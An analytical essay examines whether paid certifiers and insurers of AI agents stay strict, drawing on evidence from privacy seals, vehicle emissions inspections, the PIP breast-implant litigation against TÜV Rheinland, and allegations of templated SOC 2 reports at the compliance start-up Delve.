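Subscribers may end up with better scores even if the rater treats everyone honestly. For example, two equally secure suppliers might each have ten faults on record, three of them errors because they concern computers the supplier sold last year and no longer owns. One supplier subscribes, studies the list, gets the three errors removed and repairs four real faults. It now has three faults on record, while the other still has ten. The four repairs made the subscriber safer, but almost half of the improvement in its record came from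 correcting the rater's errors.

In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles for security ratings, under which rated companies should be able to dispute their scores and commercial agreements should not directly affect those scores. An outsider could check whether a rater follows the second principle with the method Baghai and Becker used in India, by comparing a subscriber's score with its score from a rival rater it does not pay. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

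Raters of AI agents could sell remedies in the same way. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, publishes a guide to AIUC-1 with a six-question readiness check, followed by an invitation to test agents with Mindgard. The check can do little harm because the company labels it informal. A public ranking of agents would be a bigger concern if its publisher sold repairs to the vendors at the bottom.

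### Who pays when a certified agent fails?

AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps a certifier strict. The best-known example of insurer-backed ratings comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to crash-test cars and publish the results. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that these ratings stay honest because insurers have money at stake and need them to be accurate. The insurers who fund the ratings also pay the claims, and carmakers do not pay to be rated.

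AIUC works differently, because a partner pays the claims on its policies. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies for an insurer (the carrier), and that it preferred this to having its own balance sheet. The carriers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so after large losses, Dattani said, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less".

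Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers, gives a slightly different account. It expects most of AIUC's insurance income to come from a commission on premiums, possibly with an extra commission if claims stay low and sales reach a target. Mindgard also describes both kinds of commission. The exact split is not public, but it matters because a commission on premiums rewards AIUC for every policy sold, while one that depends on low claims gives it a reason to avoid customers likely to claim.

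Either way, AIUC earns commission and does not bear the losses, though a bad year could cost it income.

### When does one more risky agent pay?

The type of commission affects whether a certifier loses money when claims rise. In a hypothetical example, a certifier charges a vendor $50,000 a year for a certificate and also sells it insurance for a premium of $100,000. The carrier pays the certifier 15% of the premium, or $15,000. It also pays 20% of its total profit on all the policies the certifier sells, after claims and the first commission. The other policies keep that total positive, so each extra dollar of claims costs the certifier 20 cents.

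A risky agent now applies. If the certifier passes it, the certifier gains:

$50,000 + $15,000 + 20% × ($100,000 − $15,000 − expected claims)

This equals $82,000 minus a fifth of the expected claims. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

| What the certifier earns | Gain if expected claims are $50,000 | Gain if they are $300,000 | Gain if they are $500,000 | Certifying stops paying at |
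|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification fee only | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Never |
| Fee and 15% of the premium | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 | Never |
| Fee, 15% of the premium and 20% of profit | $72,000 | $22,000 | −$18,000 | $410,000 |
| Fee and whole premium, but the certifier pays all claims | $100,000 | −$150,000 | −$350,000 | $150,000 |

A commission on premiums alone makes the conflict worse, because the certifier earns more by passing the agent and loses nothing if the agent later fails. A profit-linked commission helps only when expected claims are very high. The carrier starts to lose money when expected claims reach $85,000, but the certifier still gains until they reach $410,000. At $300,000, the certifier makes $22,000 and the carrier loses $172,000.

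The profit-linked commission also stops discouraging bad risks if the other policies have already lost so much money that there is no profit to share. Another bad risk then costs the certifier nothing unless the contract carries losses into later years.

The carrier can also end the partnership. Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Cognitive Revolution that after large losses insurers would stop working with AIUC and AIUC would go out of business. This threat could influence the certifier more than the commission does. If the partnership's future profits are worth $2 million to the certifier in the example, the $22,000 gain disappears once the risky agent raises the chance of losing the partnership by 1.1 percentage points. The carrier also sees every claim on its policies, so it is more likely than any single buyer to notice a lax certifier.

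An insurer can make money from a dangerous agent by charging more. Fortune reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe each system is. Suppose the carrier charges $400,000 for an agent with expected claims of $300,000, and $100,000 for an agent with expected claims of $50,000. The carrier makes a profit on both, and the certifier earns $118,000 from the first and $72,000 from the second. Buyers see the same certificate for both agents, although the first has expected claims six times as high, so they would learn more from the premium.

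The example also assumes that the vendor buys insurance, which AIUC-1 does not require. Dattani expects some low-risk uses, such as writing advertisements, to need testing but no insurance. When a certified agent is uninsured, AIUC has only the certification fee and its reputation at stake, like any other issuer-paid rater.

### Harms that insurers do not pay for

Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurance makes companies more careful. Insurance can make them less careful because the insurer will pay for their mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by monitoring customers, making them pay part of each loss, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

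Trout finds much less potential for this with small risks and with accidents involving a company's own products, because market forces already give the company a reason to be careful. The potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product. This conclusion is notable because Trout works at AIUC, which did not fund the research, and much of what AIUC insures, such as wrong refunds and false statements to customers, is closer to the small risks and product accidents. Trout was writing about companies that develop the most advanced AI models, so the argument may not fit every agent vendor.

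One of Trout's exceptions may apply to many of them. A company with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, since it can go bankrupt instead of paying. A start-up with three employees may be in this position, and its insurer may be the only party with enough money at stake to insist on safeguards.

Even so, an insurer worries only about losses it might have to pay, and policies cap those payments. If an agent caused $200 million of damage, three-quarters of it would fall outside AIUC's maximum cover of $50 million. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes a policy with an initial limit of 15 million euros or dollars for "defined AI performance failures", so a failure outside the definition would cost the insurer nothing.

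Ross (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in February that the traditional insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI. Limiting this coverage creates demand for specialist policies like AIUC's, but leaves fewer insurers with a reason to check how safe agents are.

Insurance claims may arrive too late to correct a lenient certifier. Dattani recalled that when computer crime was new, insurers and their customers spent years in court arguing over what old policies covered. A certifier could renew an AI agent's certificate several times during a similar dispute. Dattani also said that companies often write off smaller losses instead of filing claims, so insurers may not see them.

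Some people harmed by an agent will never make a claim. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring agent may not know that an agent was involved, and a patient may not find out that an agent leaked their medical record. Liability insurance usually pays only if the victim has a legal claim and pursues it. The controls in AIUC-1's society area deal partly with harms to the public, so insurance gives AIUC the least incentive to keep those controls strict.

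### The case for bundling

Selling these services together also has advantages. A team that has tested many agents knows which safeguards attackers can get around, and a very small vendor may be unable to fix its agent without that knowledge. If AIUC were barred from helping, some agents would be less safe, even if their certificates became more trustworthy. The vendor could hire another firm for the repairs, but would have to pay that firm to learn how the agent works.

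Testing also gives insurers information they lack. Testudo, a start-up that sells insurance for AI, told Ross that it could quote a price within an hour from basic facts about the customer's business, its AI model and how it uses that model. AIUC can base its prices on thousands of test attacks against the agent itself. If it can tell good agents from bad ones more accurately, it can charge careful vendors less, which gives the others a reason to improve.

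Claims could then improve the tests, because an insurer learns which faults cost money and can ask the certifier to look for them. Kvist points to the UL mark on electrical products as a precedent, since insurers paid for the laboratory behind it and had data on what was going wrong. So far, though, insurers have few claims to learn from. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which supports AIUC's approach, accepts that insurers cannot reward good behaviour effectively until someone can model the risks accurately.

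Other companies also combine evaluation with insurance, though they started differently. Armilla, a Canadian firm, started with AI audits and evaluations and now sells liability insurance as a managing general agent, according to *Armilla AI*, a profile from the insurance market Lloyd's.

Why You Should Join expects a combined service to cost vendors less than hiring several consultants and answering a separate questionnaire from every large customer. Kvist told Cognitive Revolution that annual certification fees run from five to six figures, so any saving would matter most to small vendors. But some of the benefits don't depend on the certifier earning more when an agent passes. A carrier could share its claims data with a certifier that receives no commission, much as car insurers support the crash-test institute, but the testing would need another source of funding.

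## What do product certification and inspection show?

Private firms have approved websites, cars and medical devices for decades, usually paid by whoever needs the approval. Researchers and courts have checked some of these approvals against the actual condition of what was approved. Nobody appears to have done this for AI agent certificates, so these older markets offer the closest evidence of what such a check might find.

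### Privacy seals and untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe, an American certifier, sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed it, and many visitors took it as a general sign of honest business.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether websites with the seal were safer than others. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned them for spyware.

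Of roughly half a million popular websites, 924 had a TRUSTe seal. Fifty of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measures, compared with 2.5% of the websites without the seal.

A seal is evidence that a website is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

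Dishonest sites gain a lot from looking honest, so they will buy a trust seal if it is easy to get. Economists call this adverse selection. In January 2006, TRUSTe's members included Maxmoolah.com, which offered "free" gifts. Its sign-up form brought 485 emails a week to a test address. Another member made advertising software that posed as a printer driver to reinstall itself after being removed.

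TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. Some of its requirements, such as a working unsubscribe function, only repeated the law. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and did not require any member to change anything in response.

TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, though the difference was smaller. He made this comparison because TRUSTe's members may have run more complex websites, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

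A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A website could send hundreds of emails without breaking its privacy policy or TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's results do not prove that TRUSTe misapplied its rules, but they suggest that the seal meant much less than visitors supposed. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's finding when an early version appeared. It replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified website had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. If unusually bad websites apply, a certifier can reject some and improve the rest, and its members may still be worse than the sites that never applied. Buyers could likewise learn little from an AI agent certifier's published failure rate unless they also knew what kind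 of vendor applies.

TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measures. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% by January 2000 and 3.4% by January 2006, when TRUSTe had 1,554 members. These figures cover the whole membership list, so they are not directly comparable with the 5.4% among popular websites. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years and had to assume that they had not changed.

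Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and later members benefited from the reputation those companies had given the seal. AIUC-1's well-known early customers may therefore be a poor basis for judging it, since later applicants may be quite different.

### The checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe promised to recertify each member every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, accused it of failing to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The commission also objected that TRUSTe had let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008.

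TRUSTe settled for $200,000 (The Register, *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges*, 2014), which is less than $200 for each missed check. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it certifies companies. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the accusations.

TRUSTe's seal looked the same on a website whether or not TRUSTe had reviewed the site that year, so visitors could not have noticed the checks it missed. Buyers would have the same problem with AIUC-1's quarterly retests if they saw only the certificate. Publishing the date of each agent's latest retest would let buyers notice a missed one.

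### Emissions tests and local competition

TRUSTe set its own undemanding standard. Private stations that test vehicle emissions must apply a government standard, but they can still be lenient.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less. But most stations also repaired cars, which was worth far more. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

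About 93% of cars passed inspection. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Bennett and colleagues estimate that one more rival led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. They calculate that without rivals that close, cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years.

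Busy areas might have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as better-maintained cars. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, then looked for patterns that only competition would explain:

- **Stations without customers to lose.** Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby.
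- **Cars that were easier to pass dishonestly.** A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the car. Stations could pass cars from 2000 or earlier with two of these indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
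- **Owners who rarely switched.** Competition did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to change stations.

New York inspection stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. New auditors of AI agents will also need customers quickly, but unlike the stations, they can offer lower prices.

Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively show causation, because owners choose where to open inspection stations. Evidence from Chile is stronger on this point because the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area.

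*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million Chilean inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. In 13 areas, the government had added a competing inspection firm, mainly because the number of vehicles had grown. The paper compares pass rates for the same vehicles and firms before and after the new firm arrived.

The chance of passing the full emissions and safety inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points at the existing firms. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting vehicles as before. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, which suggests that the existing firms wanted a reputation for easy tests before drivers had a choice.

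Adding a competitor had the largest effect where there had been only one firm, and further competitors made little difference. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most stations may already have been lenient before another rival arrived. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing firms, they also found almost no effect.

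Barahona and colleagues conclude that governments should give each area to a single firm and make firms compete for the contract. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do this. The April 2026 draft presents single-firm areas as the only solution, but the abstract of a later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, describes them only as effective in reducing approval rates. A monopoly could also be slow or expensive. In Chile, inspections became 26% shorter after a competitor arrived, but the researchers could not tell whether the stations had become more efficient or less careful.

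AIUC-1 recently made the same change from one auditor to several. Based on the Chilean results, this is when rigour would be expected to fall most. AIUC-1 has some protection that the Chilean system lacked, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself and reviews each audit before issuing a certificate. An auditor trying to please a vendor could be lenient about documents and policies, but could not on its own pass an agent that had failed AIUC's attacks. Competition between AIUC-1 and a rival certificate would be closer to the Chilean case, because each certifier would control the whole result.

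Most drivers want their car to pass an emissions test whether or not it pollutes, because other people breathe most of the fumes. A vendor has a similar incentive if its agent's mistakes mainly harm other people. The agent's buyer usually wants a strict test, and could refuse certificates from lenient auditors if it knew which auditors were lenient. But a buyer that wants a certificate only to satisfy its own regulator or customers has no reason to refuse them.

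### How TÜV Rheinland missed the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. In 2010, health inspectors found that many of its implants contained an industrial-grade silicone gel that PIP had used since October 2002 without declaring it. By then, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because of the risk of early rupture and inflammation.

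The European Union required a certifier, known as a notified body, to approve silicone implants before they could carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. In 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants, and it renewed the approval three times. It also examined the design of the silicone implants and certified it in March 2004, when PIP had already been using the wrong gel for more than a year.

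PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel whenever they knew an audit was coming. They also removed purchases of it from the purchasing database, but they did not falsify the entries for the approved gel, which came from a single supplier. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, those entries showed no purchases of approved gel in 2004. PIP made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together.

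TÜV's auditors had visited the purchasing department, and they told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The auditors could also have asked the approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it looked, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel from PIP's many raw materials, separate the silicone implants from its other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said the comparison would have made sense only if there had already been signs of a problem, and that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland adds that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants.

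The courts disagreed about this for a decade.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV is liable to women and distributors |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is not liable, so hundreds of women must repay their compensation |
| January 2017 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV is liable in two further cases |
| February 2017 | Court of Justice of the European Union | Certifiers have no general duty to inspect without warning, but must act on signs of a problem |
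| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 judgment cannot stand |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is liable in the two cases from January 2017 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was at fault, but the Lyon appeal court must reconsider the period of its liability |

Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that TÜV won the first appeal. The European ruling came from a case in which a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 from TÜV. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier did not generally have to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, the certifier had to take all necessary steps.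 The court left national law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

The Cour de cassation found that the mismatch between gel and implants in PIP's own records was an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. TÜV could not defend itself by arguing that it had no general duty to examine the records, because its auditors had already examined them.

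French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and treated TÜV as a victim of their fraud, but the civil courts held that TÜV should have noticed it. The Cour de cassation also confirmed that TÜV's French sister company, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor, was at fault. It rejected the finding that TÜV's failures had allowed PIP to use the CE mark from April 2001, because the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court overturned a Paris ruling limiting TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

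PIP was already in liquidation, so TÜV was a more promising source of compensation. The 2021 judgment, which the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence summarised in a press release, admitted the claims of 13,456 women. Each was to receive a €3,000 advance for anxiety, about €40 million in total, before medical experts assessed their full losses. The final amounts remained open because part of the judgment went back to the Lyon court in 2023.

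The court turned away another 6,205 claimants because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified. A company harmed by an AI agent could face the same difficulty, because it would have to show that the certificate covered the version, tools and settings it was using at the time, and few buyers keep such records.

In 2024, the Cour de cassation ruled twice more that a certifier could be liable if it should have made surprise inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). But EU law created TÜV's role to protect patients. Certifiers of AI agents under a private standard such as AIUC-1 have no comparable role, so an injured buyer would probably have a weaker claim. A certifier can also try to exclude liability in its terms, as TRUSTe did by forbidding visitors to rely on its certificates.

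None of the courts found that TÜV had ignored the fraud to keep PIP as a customer. An independent certifier could have made the same mistake if it had announced its audits and looked only at procedures. Such mistakes are a particular concern for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which also rest on a review of procedures.

Auditors of AI agents could run a check like the one TÜV missed. If a vendor claims that its agent runs on a particular model, the vendor's bills from the model's supplier should roughly match the number of requests the agent has handled. A large shortfall would suggest that the agent was sending some requests to a cheaper, untested model.

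### Why some certifiers stay strict

BBBOnLine, which was linked to the Better Business Bureau, had stricter requirements than its rival TRUSTe. A website had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 members in Edelman's sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of websites without its seal. The sample is small, so four more untrustworthy members would have erased the difference, which is not statistically significant.

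BBBOnLine reviewed websites carefully even though they paid it up to $7,000 a year, so payment by the rated company does not always make a certifier lax. Edelman thinks the bureau's tradition of self-regulation protected it from the temptation to issue easy certificates, and its local staff could assess applicants better. But the reviews were slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants when it had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe's weaker seal attracted far more members.

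A strict certifier may therefore need an owner that can accept slow growth. The Better Business Bureau had other activities, while AIUC has venture investors who expect it to expand.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which Kvist cites as a precedent for AIUC, may owe its reputation for rigour to funding from insurers. Fire insurers would have had good reason to want strict tests, because they lose money when a faulty product burns down an insured building.

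This explanation is plausible, but UL's reputation alone does not show that the insurers' money produced it. Electrical products also suit laboratory testing, because testing one sample reveals a lot about the thousands made in the same factory, and a fire is hard to conceal and often leads to a claim. The precedent supports AIUC's arrangement less well than Kvist suggests, because AIUC does not pay the claims on its policies.

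New York emissions stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when rivals opened nearby, because their customers could not leave. Barahona and colleagues note that researchers documented similar problems in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants have to report their emissions through outside auditors.

### Do these lessons apply to AI agents?

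Two features of these markets clearly carry over to ratings of AI agents. Buyers of agents cannot see most faults, just as a patient cannot examine the gel in an implant. Raters also depend on repeat customers, because certificates expire and vendors must renew them. A vendor that receives a harsh audit can hire a different auditor the next year, just as a driver whose car fails inspection can take it to a different garage.

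The biggest difference between agents and physical products is how quickly they can change. A toaster does not change after its test, and a manufacturer that wants to use cheaper parts has to buy them and alter its production. PIP had to buy, store and hide its unapproved gel, which left traces that auditors could have found. An agent's vendor can replace the model for every customer within minutes, and the model may change without the vendor intending it if the company that supplies it releases an update. An annual audit is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a toaster, even if the auditor is completely honest.

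Software also makes surprise checks easier. Inspectors had to travel to PIP's factory, but a certifier can contact many agents over the internet. It could pose as an ordinary customer, as SiteAdvisor's software did when it filled in sign-up forms, and send a few test requests every week. Without warning, the vendor could not easily prepare a special version for the test. This would work for a public customer-service agent, but a certifier would need the bank's permission to test an agent that works inside a bank's private systems.

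## What do security audits show?

SOC 2 reports are the closest equivalent in today's software market to certificates for AI agents. The audited company pays for either one, and some audit firms now offer both. Accountants have issued SOC 2 reports since 2011, and in 2026 a dispute about Delve, a company that sells compliance software, let outsiders see in unusual detail how some companies obtain them.

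### How a company buys a SOC 2 report

In a Type I SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's security controls are suitably designed. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. Companies often advertise either one as a certification, a mistake that *The Risks of Quick‑Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know*, in the Journal of Accountancy, addresses.

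The audited company describes its systems and lists its controls. The accountant then designs and carries out the tests and writes the conclusions. Under the AICPA's standards, accountants must stay independent throughout and may not take on any of management's duties.

The audited company also chooses the accountant, often through an introduction from a software company. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of businesses that sell tools for preparing an audit, some promising "compliance" within weeks or even hours. They have spent heavily to appear at the top of search results. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some refer customers to a network of accountants. These are often small firms, sometimes with staff overseas.

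The tools let an accountant collect data directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. But the referrals also give the accountant a reason to please the software company. Suppose an accounting firm charges $3,000 for a report and receives 300 clients a year from one software company, worth $900,000. A critical report on one client embarrasses the software company, which promised an easy audit. If the report raises the chance of losing the referrals by 1 percentage point, the firm's expected income next year falls by $9,000, three times its fee for the report.

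Low fees also limit how much an accountant can test. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours, or 15 minutes for each of 80 controls. Accountants with so little time may just ask the client whether a control works, without checking.

Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized accounting firms face intense pressure on fees. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from some firms are identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with these cheaper firms, so O'Brien has a commercial reason to criticise them.

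Few people can check whether O'Brien is right, because SOC 2 reports are confidential. The audited company may share its report with customers who need it, but each customer sees only its own suppliers' reports. The identical passages become obvious only to someone who can compare many reports from the same auditor.

### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. Their software was supposed to use AI to prepare companies for SOC 2 and other audits in days instead of months. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted Delve, which raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million.

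In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that the company had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports. The email also said that Delve, not the auditors, was writing the reports. Kaushik replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but that the accusation was false and the clients' audits were valid.

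In March, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long article on the newsletter site Substack, accused the company of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone at one of Delve's clients, who investigated with people from several other clients. They had downloaded the drafts before Delve closed access to them.

DeepDelver describes software with ready-made answers that a client could accept, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, three invented security incidents and a list of ten standard risks. Delve also gave each client a public "trust page" that showed the client as secure before it had done any work. DeepDelver's company never had the penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that its page listed.

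Delve's low price should have been a warning. The company first asked for $15,000 and said several times that it would lose money on anything less. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000, including a second audit and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says Delve later told the client that an automated scan would be enough instead of the penetration test.

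The leaked files included drafts of 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and another about cloud architecture also appeared in 493. Corporate Compliance Insights took this to mean that 493 reports were nearly identical, but two shared sentences cannot establish that. Many small software companies use similar systems, so shared descriptions of them would not be surprising.

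The 259 drafts of Type II reports are stronger evidence, because their repeated text included test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had the same conclusions. Each stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because, during the audit period, the client had no security incidents, lost no customers and made no significant changes to key staff. They also shared a sentence with the same word missing.

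It is very unlikely that all 259 statements about staff were true. If only one company in 50 made a significant staff change during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be 0.98²⁵⁹, or about 0.5%. At a rate of one in ten, the chance would be practically zero. So at least some of these conclusions probably did not come from examining the client.

DeepDelver found the same conclusions in drafts to which clients had not yet added a description of their company. An auditor could still have replaced the standard text with real results before signing. DeepDelver says several audit firms signed the template unchanged, while Delve says the firms tested the controls themselves.

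| Accusation | Delve's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | The auditors' working papers |
| Delve supplied fake evidence of meetings and tests | It supplied templates, which are standard in the industry | Clients' calendars, logs and test records |
| The "US-based" auditors were Indian firms with American fronts | Clients can choose their own auditor or an established firm from Delve's network | Licences, staff lists and records of who did the work |
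| Delve sold another start-up's software as its own | The code's licence allowed commercial use, and Delve had rebuilt much of it | The code and its licence notices |

The replies in the table come from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* and Kaushik and Kocalar's *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks*. The reply about templates is reasonable for policies, since most companies need similar rules on passwords or laptops. It is much weaker for test results, because nobody can know the result of a test before running it.

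DeepDelver is not a neutral source either. The article is anonymous, and its author admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when the software passed false answers to customers. But DeepDelver published the files, so anyone can check the argument about the drafts by repeating the text searches, without relying on the author's honesty.

### What happened to Delve

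In early April, Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which the accelerator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote "We have asked Delve to leave YC" because founders have to be able to trust each other. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways". Tan's message followed the accusation that Delve had taken software from another Y Combinator company, so it is not a judgement on the audits.

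Kaushik and Kocalar called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign", but Delve offered clients free new audits and penetration tests and dropped substandard audit firms from its network, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Kaushik admitted that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Dropping those firms is hard to reconcile with Delve's earlier description of its network as established and independent, though it doesn't prove that Delve knew about bad audits when they happened. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists several clients that moved to competitors, including Lovable and Wispr Flow.

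The accusations have also reached the courts. On 27 March, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program for working with AI models. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Mercor, a recruiting start-up, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that on 5 April, two people suing Mercor in a federal court in Texas filed a complaint that also named LiteLLM's maker and Delve.

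The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. This allegation goes further than the published analysis, which found shared text in 493 of 494 drafts. The plaintiffs also treat LiteLLM's decision to leave Delve as an admission that the audit was inadequate, but a company with a sound report might also leave a supplier that its customers no longer trusted. When ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case in April, no court had found any defendant liable.

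Another Delve client, Context AI, which works on AI agents, later disclosed a security incident, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. Neither incident shows that the audits were fake. Even a careful SOC 2 audit covers only certain controls during a limited period, and attackers break into well-run companies too. If 3% of software companies disclosed an incident each year, we would expect about 15 of 500 Delve clients to do so. Showing that Delve's audits were worse would require comparing its clients with similar companies that used other software, as Edelman did with websites that had a privacy seal.

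Many large customers of DeepDelver's company never opened the report, but others sent questionnaires or asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company could not answer honestly and lost several deals. These requests exposed a problem that the signed report had not revealed.

### What the AICPA has done

The AICPA relies mainly on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work, normally every three years. The firm under review chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates a milder version of the conflict that peer review is meant to control. According to the AICPA, the reviewer must include SOC 2 engagements if the firm does them.

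A reviewer who looked at only one SOC 2 file could easily miss a copied report, because its text might seem normal. The AICPA therefore told reviewers in May 2026 that one file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). It advised them to ask how the firm uses outside software and whether its audits take a realistic amount of time. If the risk seems higher, they should select several engagements, often about five, and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

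Comparing a firm's audit reports with one another works well for detecting copying when copying is common. If half of the reports came from the same template, five chosen at random would include at least two of them 81% of the time. If only a fifth came from the template, the chance would be 26%. A reviewer who notices suspiciously short audits can improve these odds by choosing those files.

Reviewers must classify an audit as "nonconforming" if it fails to follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then receive a poor review and have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to check finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early whenever a firm with SOC 2 clients was due for review. Experts also re-examine some reviewers' work.

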